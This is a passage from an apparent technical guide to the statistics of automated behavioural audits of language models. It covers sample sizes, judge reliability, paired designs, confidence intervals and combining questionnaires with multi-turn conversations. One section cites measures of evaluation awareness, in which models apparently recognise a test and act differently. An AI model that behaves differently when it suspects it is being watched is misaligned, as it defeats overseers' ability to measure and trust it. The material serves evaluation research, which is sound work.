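Whether longer conversations distinguish two targets better depends on how the behaviour arises. If one target has a 5% chance of giving in at each turn and another has a 10% chance, 40% and 65% of their conversations will include giving in after ten turns, a gap of 25 points. After twenty turns, the figures are 64% and 88%, a gap of 24 points, at twice the cost. But if both targets hold out for twelve turns and only one gives in after that, no number of ten-turn conversations will reveal the difference. In debates run by Geng and colleagues, models' stated positions settled early while their chosen actions kept changing, so ending a conversation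 once the stated position settles could miss later changes in behaviour.

A researcher can test this on a pilot of 20-turn conversations by having the judge also score each transcript after five and ten turns, which adds about 7 cents per conversation. If these early scores rank the targets in the same order as the full-transcript scores, shorter conversations are probably enough. The first ten turns of a 20-turn conversation aren't quite equivalent to a 10-turn conversation, since an auditor told it has twenty turns may apply pressure more slowly than one told it has ten. Petri can show the auditor how many turns it has used, but this is off by default.

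### What cheaper auditors and judges lose

In the cached example, the target costs 24 cents, the auditor 17 and the judge 6. Using GPT-6 Luna as both auditor and judge would make those two roles almost free, but the total would only fall from 48 cents to 25, because the target would still cost 24.

Replacing only the judge saves 13%, but a weak judge can underrate a much larger share of the serious conversations. Gautam and colleagues took the conversations that GPT-5 had placed in the two most serious categories and counted how often their local judges gave them a mild grade or a pass. The smallest judge, with 4 billion parameters, did so in 44% of cases. The judges with 35 and 122 billion parameters did so in about 10%, and GPT-5 itself did so in 4% when it scored the same transcripts again. GPT-5's own mistakes can't explain the 40-point gap between it and the smallest judge.

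Missed failures also offset the savings. If a judge misses 44% of rare failures in both models and raises no false alarms, the measured difference between the models shrinks to 56% of its true size. The noise shrinks only to about 75%, so the study needs about 1.8 times as many conversations to detect the difference.

The two tools' developers give different advice about judges. Meridian Labs recommends the strongest model available, with a high reasoning setting, because Petri's judge scores dozens of dimensions in one pass and researchers pay for it only once per conversation. Gautam and colleagues recommend using the same model as auditor and judge, accept a smaller judge if it is one of the two reliable ones, and turn reasoning off because they know of no proven gain in reliability. They argue that most of a judge's influence cancels out when researchers compare targets. However, the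 judge's influence did not cancel out for Claude's lead over GPT on MindEval, and in Bloom's tests GPT-5 was a less consistent judge without extended reasoning. At Opus 5.5 prices, 2,000 tokens of reasoning cost 4 cents per transcript, which is cheap compared with running more conversations to average out the noise.

Meridian Labs says a weak auditor is the most common cause of disappointing audits. Petri's judge scores each conversation for auditor failure and for getting stuck in loops, and the manual advises dropping or rerunning conversations where the audit failed. If a cheap auditor fails in a fifth of its conversations, each usable one costs 25% more. Dropping the failures could also bias the comparison if they are more common with one target than another. A very strong auditor can compress the targets' scores, as GPT-5 did in SimpleAudit. It can also use more tokens and cost more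 per token. Using GPT-5 as both auditor and judge multiplied SimpleAudit's token use by 1.8.

A model with a lower price per token can cost more per task. Franzen reports that on a set of programming tasks, Opus 5.5 at its maximum setting cost $12.82 per task, while Claude Fable 5.2 at its high reasoning setting cost $6.72 for almost the same score, although Opus's input and output tokens are half the price. Running ten pilot conversations with each candidate auditor and dividing the bill by the number of usable transcripts gives a better comparison than the price list.

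## How many conversations a comparison needs

The number of conversations depends mostly on how small a difference the study has to detect. To compare two elicitation rates, p₁ and p₂, a researcher needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

conversations per model. This is a special case of the sample-size formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. The square bracket adds the variances of a single yes-or-no result from each model. For rates of 20% and 10%, n = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01, or about 200.

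| Rates to tell apart | Conversations per model |
|---|---|
| 30% and 10% | 60 |
| 20% and 10% | 200 |
| 15% and 10% | 680 |
| 12% and 10% | 3,840 |
| 50% and 40% | 385 |

Detecting a ten-point gap takes nearly twice as many conversations in the middle of the scale as near the bottom, because yes-or-no results vary most when the rate is around 50%. Raising the power from 80% to 90% takes about a third more conversations.

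### Repeats and related scenarios

These figures assume independent conversations, each from its own scenario. With m conversations per scenario, the researcher has to multiply the figures by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where the ICC is the share of variance that lies between scenarios. With five conversations per scenario and an ICC of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the researcher needs 600 conversations instead of 200, from 120 scenarios. More conversations per scenario would reduce the number of scenarios further, but never below 200 × 0.5 = 100.

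Variants of one scenario, like repeats, add less information than new scenarios. With its diversity setting at 0.2, Bloom builds a suite of 50 from ten distinct scenarios and four variations of each. If results from a scenario and its variations correlate at 0.5, those 50 conversations provide as much information as about 17 independent ones.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked the design effect against real results from a school mathematics test built from templates. The standard deviation of the average score was 2.7 percentage points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Using an ICC of 0.74 from a pilot on other questions, the formula predicted that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 2.77. It grew by a factor of 3.52 on the questions set aside for checking.

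The formula's prediction was too low because the formula is meant for an unlimited supply of templates. The 100-template samples contained three-quarters of one set and nearly half of another, so they differed from each other less than the formula predicts. When Qiu corrected for this, the prediction rose to 3.49. Researchers need the same correction when they sample from a fixed library, such as Petri's 170 or so scenarios, to estimate the average over that library. The simple formula is correct for scenarios from a generator that could keep writing new ones.

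Results from earlier models can serve as the pilot. On a programming test with tasks from 12 software projects, results from ten earlier systems predicted the effect of using fewer projects to within 3% for a typical new system, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. Individual systems differed a good deal, so it makes sense to recalculate the ICC with the new results.

Lowering the target's temperature doesn't reduce the number of conversations needed either. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives the example of true-or-false questions where a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between questions is 1/12, and randomness in the answers adds 1/6, for a total of 1/4 with one answer per question. At temperature 0 the randomness disappears, but every probability becomes 0 or 1, so the variance between questions alone rises to 1/4,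 and repeating the questions can no longer reduce the total.

### Running both models on the same scenarios

When two models go through the same scenarios, a hard scenario tends to lower both scores, so part of its effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. In the first example, a target scored 3, 7, 4, 6, 2, 8, 5 and 5 on eight scenarios, for a mean of 5. If a second target scores 5, 7, 6, 6, 3, 9, 5 and 7 on the same scenarios, its mean is 6.

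If these scores are treated as two separate samples, the difference between their means has a standard error of 0.94 and a 95% interval from −1.0 to 3.0. A paired analysis first subtracts the scores within each scenario, which gives differences of 2, 0, 2, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 2. The mean of these differences has a standard error of 0.33 and a 95% interval from 0.2 to 1.8.

The separate-samples formula is wrong for these data because it adds the two variances and ignores the covariance, which measures how much the two models' scores rise and fall together. Here that makes the standard error nearly three times too large and loses the precision gained by using the same scenarios for both models. If one model tended to score low where the other scored high, the standard error would be too small.

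For planning, the paired formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives the number of scenarios as

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/m + σ_B²/m) / δ²,

where δ is the difference to detect, σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' conversation variances, and ω² is the variance, across scenarios, of the true difference between the models. The next table applies it to rates of 20% and 10%, with an ICC of 0.5 for both models and a correlation of 0.5 between their scenario averages:

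| Design | Scenarios | Conversations per model |
|---|---|---|
| Different scenarios, one conversation each | 197 | 197 |
| Same scenarios, one conversation each | 150 | 150 |
| Different scenarios, five conversations each | 118 | 590 |
| Same scenarios, five conversations each | 71 | 355 |

Pairing reduces the number of conversations needed by 24% with one conversation per scenario and by 40% with five. The reduction is larger with five because pairing cancels only the variance between scenarios, and repeating each scenario shrinks the remaining variance. In a probe with an ICC of 0.2, pairing would reduce the number by only about 10% with one conversation per scenario.

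An arithmetic error in the paper's example understates the benefit of pairing. For two models whose question scores each have a variance of 1/12 and correlate at 0.5, the paper says that pairing cuts the variance of the difference from 1/6 to 1/9. The correct figure is 1/6 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, so pairing cuts the variance by half rather than a third. Detecting a three-point difference would then take about 730 questions instead of the published 969.

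The usual method for paired yes-or-no results is McNemar's test, which uses only the scenarios where the models differ. Suppose two models are tested on the same 150 scenarios. The first shows the behaviour in 30 and the second in 15, including 8 where both show it. Only the first model therefore shows it in 22 scenarios, and only the second in 7. If the models were equally prone to the behaviour, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.8% of the time.

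### Intervals for small samples

The usual 95% confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results roughly follow a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true rates. Even with 100 questions, these intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

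The problem is easiest to see with 20 conversations:

| Method | Behaviour in 2 of 20 | Behaviour in 0 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −3% to 23% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 3% to 30% | 0% to 16% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 1% to 32% | 0% to 17% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 3% to 30% | 0% to 16% |

The normal approximation gives an interval that includes negative rates in one case and has zero width in the other. The Wilson interval avoids both problems by including the true rates that are compatible with the result, using the standard error each rate would imply. Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

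Their simulations somewhat favor the Bayesian method because they drew the true rates from the same distribution that the method assumes, which makes its coverage correct by construction. In further tests with other distributions, the method still generally did no worse than the normal approximation.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compared a wider range of methods for samples of 15 to 100. The Wilson interval again did best for a single rate. For the difference between two models on the same items, an adjusted interval by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues and ran much faster. Arawjo's software, evalstats, picks a method automatically and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

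Both studies advise against the bootstrap for small samples. A bootstrap draws new samples from the observed data, with replacement, and uses the spread of their averages as the margin of error. If the behaviour never appeared in 20 conversations, it can't appear in the new samples either, so the interval again has zero width.

### When there are few scenarios

A researcher who runs several conversations per scenario can use clustered standard errors, which include the covariance between results from the same scenario. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* found a clustered standard error three times the simple one. A cluster bootstrap serves the same purpose by resampling scenarios with all their conversations.

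Both methods estimate the variance between scenarios from the scenarios in the study, so they need a fair number of scenarios. In the mathematics test, Qiu found that nominal 95% cluster bootstrap intervals had 97% coverage with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten. On the programming test, coverage was 53% with two projects and zero with one, since resampling a single project always returns the same project. Widening the simple interval with an ICC from a pilot restored coverage to between 93% and 98%. A company that has written only six scenarios could use an ICC from an earlier study of similar ones.

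A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates the rates for all scenarios together. It treats each scenario's rate as a draw from a common distribution and pulls extreme results towards the overall average, most strongly for scenarios with few conversations. Suppose the overall rate is 20%, the ICC is 0.5, and all five conversations from one scenario show the behaviour. The scenario's own result then gets a weight of about 0.833, and its estimated rate is 0.833 × 100% + 0.167 × 20% ≈ 87%. With only two conversations, both showing the behaviour, the estimate would be 73%.

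In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) provide the UK AI Security Institute's software for such models and recommend it even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* used the same software and found that varying the amount of data changed one estimated effect only a quarter as much as with the cluster bootstrap.

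An estimate from a small sample can be stable but wrong, because its stability comes partly from the statistical model's assumptions. With six scenarios, the assumed spread between scenarios strongly affects the width of the interval, so a researcher should try several plausible values. NIST found that a related kind of model estimated uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods but relied on more assumptions, some of which researchers can check against the data.

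### Rare behaviours

If a behaviour never appears in 100 independent conversations, its true rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, the chance of not seeing it in 100 conversations is 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%. In general, if a behaviour never appears in n conversations, the upper limit on its true rate is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 conversations and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000.

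The 3% limit is too low if scenarios are repeated or the judge misses failures. If the 100 conversations come from 20 scenarios with an ICC of 0.5, they provide about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 9%. A judge that misses 44% of serious failures, as SimpleAudit's smallest judge did, raises the limit from 3% to about 5%.

Comparing two models on a rare behaviour is harder still. If one model shows the behaviour in none of 100 conversations and the other in five of 100, Fisher's exact test, a common method for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.06. Distinguishing a rate of 2% from 1% with 80% power takes about 2,300 conversations per model. A researcher can make the behaviour more common by choosing scenarios that provoke it, but the result then describes those scenarios and not ordinary use.

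### Many outcomes

Petri's judge scores 38 dimensions by default. If two models don't differ on any of them, 38 independent tests at the 5% level will produce about two false alarms on average (38 × 0.05 = 1.9), with an 86% chance of at least one. Petri's dimensions overlap, so false alarms tend to occur together. The average stays at 1.9, but some studies will have none and others will have several that look like a consistent pattern.

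The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each dimension must then reach p < 0.0013, and telling 20% from 10% takes about 410 conversations per model instead of 200. Holm's method gives the same protection with slightly more power. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/38, the next with 0.05/37 and so on, and stops at the first that fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences, rather than the chance of any false alarm.

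Comparing models multiplies the number of tests further, since 16 models make 120 pairs. *evalci* corrects for every pair, including those a researcher might leave out of the report. Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf method for 30 or more items, because it accounts for correlation between tests and so loses less power. Luettgau and colleagues argue that a hierarchical model needs no correction, because it estimates everything at once. Such a model reduces false alarms by pulling extreme results towards the average, but the size of the reduction depends on its assumptions.

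Choosing one main dimension before the study avoids most of the extra conversations that correcting for 38 tests would require. The researcher can test that dimension at the full 5% level and treat any differences on the other 37 as hypotheses to test with a new set of conversations.

### Standard deviations over three repetitions

Some studies repeat a whole evaluation three times and use the standard deviation of the results as an error bar, as Gupta and colleagues did for Bloom. If the three results follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate. With ten repetitions, it runs from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

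The standard deviation also differs from the standard error, which for the average of three repetitions is smaller by a factor of √3. But with only three results, the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 1.96 to 4.30, so the interval extends 4.30 / √3 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations either side of the average. For an elicitation rate of 30% with a standard deviation of 4 points, the interval runs from about 20% to 40%.

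Calculating the interval from the individual conversations is better. If the three suites contain 100 independent conversations each, the standard error of the overall rate is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 300) ≈ 2.6 points, and the interval runs from about 25% to 35%. If all three suites reuse the same 100 scenarios, the researcher has to average the results for each scenario before calculating the standard error. The error bar over repetitions would then be misleading in another way, because it would leave out the variance between scenarios.

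### Errors that a larger sample doesn't reduce

All these calculations treat the judge and its instructions as fixed. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) also includes the variation from choosing other judges and prompts. In its tests on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included this variation. Intervals that leave it out become less reliable as the sample grows, because they shrink around a value that depends on one judge.

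For a safety test with 141 items, Messing projected that using three judges and three prompt wordings would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost. These figures apply when the result is meant to hold for other judges, and are too conservative for a comparison whose conclusions are limited to its named judges.

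A judge that favours one model can also create a difference where people would see none, and adding conversations only makes that difference more statistically significant. Arawjo found in simulations that high agreement with human raters doesn't prevent this. On rating scales, the risk of false positives was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers often call almost perfect.

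In prediction-powered inference, the proposed remedy, people score a random subset of the conversations. Researchers then use the average gap between the human scores and the judge's to correct the result for the whole set. If the judge's scores explain 40% of the variance in the human scores, 100 human-scored conversations give about the same precision as 150 would without the judge, even if the judge scores many thousands.

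### Sample sizes in practice

Published audits vary widely in size. The last column of this table gives the lowest rate that each could tell from 10% with 80% power, assuming different scenarios for each model and, where there are two conversations per scenario, an ICC of 0.5:

| Audit | Conversations per model | Detectable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom, one suite in the test of known quirks | 50 | 32% |
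| Bloom, one benchmark suite | 100 | 25% |
| Bloom, three benchmark suites together | 300 | 18% |
| Petri 2.0 results | 362 from 181 seed instructions | 19% |
| Anthropic's audits of new models | 2,300 from about 1,150 scenarios | 13% |

The last row comes from *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of Anthropic's method that also mentions about 30 scored dimensions. These figures improve if the models share scenarios, as they did in the Petri results, and the analysis is paired.

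Bloom's suites are large enough to detect the big differences in its tests of altered models, but too small to rank models whose scores differ by a few points. Anthropic published 95% intervals for Petri 2.0 without explaining how it calculated them. If it treated the six scores from each seed instruction as independent, and they correlate at 0.5, the intervals are too narrow by a factor of √(1 + 5 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9.

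Even 2,300 conversations are too few for some comparisons in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a measure in which a judge looked for signs that a model had internally recognized a test and acted on it. The judge found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. If each figure rests on 2,300 conversations from 1,150 scenarios, the standard error of a difference is about 1.8 points. The seven-point gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is then about four standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. The one-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 is about half a standard error, and confirming it would take about 36,000 independent conversations per model.

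An audit of this size can detect a difference of about 0.1 points in average scores if the scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. The "slight regression" on overall misaligned behaviour that Anthropic reported for Mythos 5.1 could therefore have been real but too small to matter. Readers need the size of the difference and its paired interval to judge.

Showing that two models behave the same requires a separate sample-size calculation, because a small study will usually find no significant difference whether or not one exists. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets in advance how large a difference would matter, then tests whether the true difference is smaller. It also compares two samples from the same model to check that the method finds no difference when there is none. To show that two models, each with a true rate of 10%, are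 within 5 points of each other, a researcher needs about 620 independent conversations per model for 80% power.

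## Designs that combine questionnaires with conversations

Distinguishing an elicitation rate of 20% from one of 10% takes about 200 conversations per model for each value. Cheaper tests, such as questionnaires, can reduce the number of conversations needed by helping researchers choose which values to measure this way, or by making the conversation scores more precise. Questionnaire items asked during a conversation can also show whether the conversation changes the model's answers about itself.

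### Choosing values by questionnaire

Psychiatric researchers face a similar problem, because clinical interviews cost far more than questionnaires. *Feasibility and acceptability of a two-phase survey* describes the standard two-phase design, in which people first fill in a screening questionnaire and researchers then interview a random subsample. Statisticians also call this double sampling.

Suppose a developer has updated a model and wants to know which of 40 narrow values changed, such as fairness to absent workers or candour about mistakes. A two-phase study would go like this:

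1. Both versions answer a questionnaire in many wordings, and the researcher ranks the 40 values by how far their scores moved.
2. The researcher probes the ten values that moved most, using conversations.
3. The researcher also probes ten of the other thirty, chosen at random.
4. In any estimate for all 40 values, each of these random ten counts three times, because it stands for three values.

Probing 20 values instead of 40 cuts the cost from about $7,700 to $3,800, assuming 200 conversations per version for each value and the earlier price of 48 cents per conversation.

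Step 3 is necessary because questionnaires predict other behaviour only weakly. If the changes in questionnaire and conversation scores correlate at 0.3 across values and are roughly normally distributed, the ten values that moved most on the questionnaire will include only about four of the ten that moved most in conversation. Ten values picked at random would include two or three. Even with a correlation of 0.8, the ten chosen by questionnaire would include only about seven.

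Suppose the conversations reveal a change in four of the ten flagged values and in two of the ten chosen at random from the thirty unflagged ones. Each of those two has a weight of three, so an estimated six unflagged values changed. That makes ten changed values in total, of which the questionnaire found four. Without the weights, it would seem to have found four out of six. Medical researchers call this error partial verification bias. According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, it makes a test seem better at detecting true cases than it is.

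The random group also has to be large enough. If a researcher probes ten of thirty values and finds that two have changed, that result is compatible with anything from 2 to 15 changed values among the thirty. If six of the thirty had changed and the researcher probed only three, there would be a 50% chance of finding none. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* similarly advises that, for medical tests, the random sample of people who tested negative must be large enough to include some missed cases.

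Surveys have divided their interviews between high and low scorers very differently. The German survey in *Psychiatric disorders and urbanization in Germany* selected everyone who screened positive and a random half of those who screened negative. The Australian survey in *Psychosis prevalence and physical, metabolic and cognitive co-morbidity* interviewed 1,825 people who had screened positive and only 164 who had screened negative. The Greek school survey in *Epidemiology of Alcohol Use in Late Adolescence in Greece* selected all the high scorers, 30% of the middle scorers and 10% of the low scorers. Each low scorer selected in the Greek survey counts ten times, so one unexpected result in that group can change the estimate a lot. Until value questionnaires predict behaviour better, a split closer to the German one is safer.

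### Asking the same items during a conversation

To test whether a conversation changes a model's self-description, a researcher first asks each questionnaire item several times in fresh prompts. At chosen points in a conversation, the researcher then copies the transcript, adds one item as the next user message, records the answer and discards the copy. The original conversation continues without the item. Each item needs its own copy because earlier answers can affect later ones, as *CAPE* (2025) found for Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B.

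In *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024), each of 21 models chatted briefly with a copy of itself about grammar, chess, history, a poem or a joke, and then answered the 40 items of the Portrait Values Questionnaire in separate copies of the conversation. For models without an assigned persona, the researchers compared the rankings of the ten values after different topics. The average correlation between rankings was 0.84 for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and 0.47 for Llama 2 70B Chat. Longer conversations did not reduce the correlation for the most stable models.

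These results concern the models' own values, though the models are old and nobody challenged those values in the chats. When Mixtral played Tolkien characters, the characters' ranking on each value became less consistent across topics as conversations grew longer. The correlation between topics fell from 0.42 after 3 messages to 0.16 after 43.

A low correlation between topics can also come from ordinary variation between runs. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, used three conditions to separate the two:

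- a single question in a fresh prompt
- the same question followed by four neutral requests to elaborate, in one conversation
- the same question asked five times in separate fresh prompts

The study measured models' confidence in their answers, not their values. The separate repeats show how much answers change by chance, and any further change in the conversation is drift. Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence fell by 3.2 percentage points over the conversation and by 0.4 points over the separate repeats, so the drift was 2.8 points. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed smaller differences. These estimates are rough because the study used only 15 questions per model.

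The repeats also exposed a problem with calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Gemini's fell from 0.327 on the first repeat to 0.005 on the second. The model had no memory of the first repeat, so it can't have improved, although Harshavardhan interprets the fall as natural improvement that the conversation prevented. The fall probably comes from how the study collected or scored the answers, and the comparison with the conversation is unreliable for this measure.

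Suppose a model's answers to a value item have a standard deviation of 0.5 points across fresh prompts. If the conversation doesn't change this spread, the average change across 40 conversations has a standard error of 0.5 × √2 / √40 ≈ 0.11 points, so a shift of less than about 0.2 points could be chance.

### When self-reports and behaviour move differently

A judge can score the conversation at the same points where the model answers the questionnaire. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, did this with seven models that played people with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms, or had no persona. In one experiment, they ran each combination of model, persona and prompt 50 separate times. In another, the models held 18-turn conversations with a neutral partner. At turns 6, 12 and 18, the model filled in a 12-item symptom scale, scored from 0 to 36,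 and three judges rated the transcript on a matching scale for observers.

For the high-symptom personas, self-reported scores barely changed, from 28.2 at turn 6 to 28.4 at turn 18, while the judges' ratings fell from 17.5 to 14.0. A researcher using only the questionnaire would have missed this drop. The researchers acknowledge that it may partly reflect changes of topic or the way judges read longer transcripts.

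The stable self-reports are weak evidence of whether a model's own values would last, because the persona's description stayed in the model's instructions throughout and the model could have answered from it at any turn. The runs without a persona come closer to measuring the model itself. In the separate runs, the models without a persona gave themselves an average of 14.7 points, while the judges found almost no symptoms in their accounts of a working day and gave them 2.2.

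*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* repeated the approach with assigned patient personas, assessing the models after the third, sixth and ninth exchanges of a nine-exchange conversation. Self-reported severity, on a scale from 0 to 6, rose by 0.08 to 0.22 points in four of five models and fell slightly, but not significantly, in the fifth. These small changes show that the models answered consistently, but not that they portrayed the patients accurately. In the separate runs, the models' average scores were 0.7 to 1.8 points above those of the real patients on whom the personas were based.

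Geng and colleagues had models debate each other without personas, which is closer to measuring values, and tracked both the positions the models stated and the actions they chose. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its action more often than its stated position (40.0% of cases versus 24.9%), while GPT-5 changed its action less often than its position (40.6% versus 54.7%). Questionnaire items alone could therefore understate a conversation's effect on one model's behaviour and overstate it for another.

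Asking a question in a copy of the conversation keeps it from affecting later turns, but being asked can still influence the model's answer. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters hold 100 ten-turn conversations each. After every reply, they asked the model in a separate copy to rate a state such as happiness from 0 to 9. They also estimated the same state from the model's internal activations before and after the question.

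Over the ten turns, the average rating rose for all four states, while the internal estimate fell for three of them. Asking for a rating shifted the internal estimate by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did asking a neutral question about the length of the last reply. The ratings followed the estimates made after the rating question much more closely than those made before it.

The study examined mood-like states, not values, and its models are small. If values behave similarly, an item asked at turn ten measures how the model describes itself when questioned at that point, but may not measure what guided its replies to the warehouse manager. The judge therefore still needs to score the conversation.

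### Combining cheap and expensive scores

Prediction-powered inference, which corrects a judge's scores with a small number of human scores, can also use a small number of conversations to correct any other inexpensive score, such as one from a questionnaire. Suppose a researcher has questionnaire scores for 1,000 scenarios, averaging 6.4, and runs conversations on a random 50 of them. On those 50, the questionnaire scores average 6.1 and the conversation scores average 5.0, so the questionnaire scores are 1.1 points too high on average. The combined estimate is 6.4 − 1.1 = 5.3.

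In general,

estimate = average cheap score over many scenarios + average of (conversation score − cheap score) over the subset.

If the questionnaire scores every scenario too high by the same amount, the excess appears in both terms and cancels. The result is higher than the plain average of 5.0 because the 50 scenarios had lower questionnaire scores than the rest, so they were probably harder than average.

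Correcting the bias doesn't guarantee a more precise estimate. With a very large number of cheap scores, almost all the remaining variance comes from the difference between the two scores. If both have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the difference has variance 2(1 − ρ)σ². This is smaller than σ² only when ρ is above 0.5. At 0.3 it is 1.4σ², so the researcher would do better to ignore the cheap scores. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method under that name, gives a similar example. An analysis of deforestation needed 40 hand-labelled points to reach significance when it used a poor predictive model, but 35 when it used only the labelled points.

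Giving the cheap scores a weight, λ, solves this problem:

estimate = average conversation score + λ × (average cheap score over all scenarios − average cheap score in the subset).

A weight of 1 gives the previous estimate, and a weight of 0 ignores the cheap scores. Let σ_Y and σ_F be the standard deviations of the conversation and cheap scores, and n the number of conversations. With abundant cheap scores, the variance is

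Var = [σ_Y² − 2λρσ_Yσ_F + λ²σ_F²] / n = [(λσ_F − ρσ_Y)² + (1 − ρ²)σ_Y²] / n.

The best weight is λ = ρσ_Y / σ_F, which makes the first square zero. The variance is then (1 − ρ²)σ_Y² / n, which is lower than σ_Y² / n by a fraction ρ². A correlation of 0.3 reduces the variance by 9%, so 91 conversations combined with questionnaire scores give the same precision as 100 conversations alone. With a correlation of 0.8, the reduction is 64% and 36 conversations are enough.

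The idea is much older than language models. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) takes it from simulation research, where the cheap score is called a control variate. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that survey statisticians already had both versions, called the difference estimator and the generalised regression estimator.

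*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance. According to Mani and colleagues, calculating the weight from the same conversations tends to make the confidence intervals too narrow, and can make the estimate worse than using conversations alone if the questionnaire score correlates only weakly with the conversation score. For normally distributed scores, the correlation must exceed 1/√(n − 2) to improve on conversations alone, which is 0.24 with 20 conversations and 0.14 with 50. Taking the weight from a pilot avoids the overly narrow intervals.

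When two models are compared on the same scenarios, the saving from adding a questionnaire depends on how well the difference between the models' questionnaire scores predicts the difference between their conversation scores, as *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows. Suppose the questionnaire scores reflect only how hard each scenario is. They might correlate at 0.8 with each model's conversation scores and still save nothing, because comparing the models on the same scenarios already removes the effect of the difficulty they share.

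Most applications to language models combine automatic ratings with human ones. Zhou and colleagues estimated how often people prefer one model's answers to another's, and needed up to 12.2% fewer human ratings with an off-the-shelf automatic rater. Training the rater on earlier human ratings increased the reduction to as much as 24.8%. These reductions imply correlations of only about 0.35 and 0.50 between automatic and human ratings. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a software library for these calculations, including methods for small samples.

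### Finding a cheap score for every scenario

A questionnaire gives a model one profile, for example a universalism score of +0.8. That score is the same for every scenario, so it can't predict which scenarios will have high or low conversation scores and doesn't reduce the number of conversations needed. Profiles could help only if the sample consisted of models rather than scenarios, for instance when estimating the average conversation score of 200 models from conversations with 30 of them.

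A single-turn version of each scenario supplies the missing score. In the warehouse scenario, one message would contain the request for a rota, the remark that the temps never complain, and the manager's arguments about children and January. The target replies once, and the judge scores the reply with the usual rubric. *TurnWise* (2026) compares models' replies in conversations with their replies to equivalent single prompts in this way.

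The single-turn score can't replace the conversation. In *UserSWE* (2026), which tests programming agents with simulated users, GPT-6 Astra was last of the four leading agents through the third turn but had solved the most tasks by the eighth. The combined estimate accounts for such changes because it uses each model's conversations to correct that model's single-turn average.

A separate single-turn reply can predict the effect of the scenario on a conversation, but not the chance events of one particular run, so the squared correlation between the two scores can't exceed the ICC. With an ICC of 0.4, the saving is at most 40%, even if the reply predicts the scenario's effect perfectly. A researcher can partly avoid this limit by using the conversation's own first reply as the predictor, since chance differences in that reply often affect what follows. Scenarios without a full conversation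 then need an opening message from the same auditor and one reply.

Cheap scores also cost money. At Opus 5.5 prices, a single-turn reply and its judgment cost about 3 cents, one-sixteenth of the 48 cents for a 20-turn conversation. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best split for any pair of cheap and expensive scores. With the best weight for the cheap scores, their rule becomes

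share of scenarios to run as conversations = √[(cheap cost / expensive cost) × (1 − ρ²) / ρ²].

The last column of the following table compares this split with spending the same budget on conversations alone, assuming that the scenarios already exist:

| Correlation | Variance saved if cheap scores are free | Share run as conversations | Variance at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 79% | 6% higher |
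| 0.5 | 25% | 43% | 2% lower |
| 0.6 | 36% | 33% | 10% lower |
| 0.8 | 64% | 19% | 36% lower |

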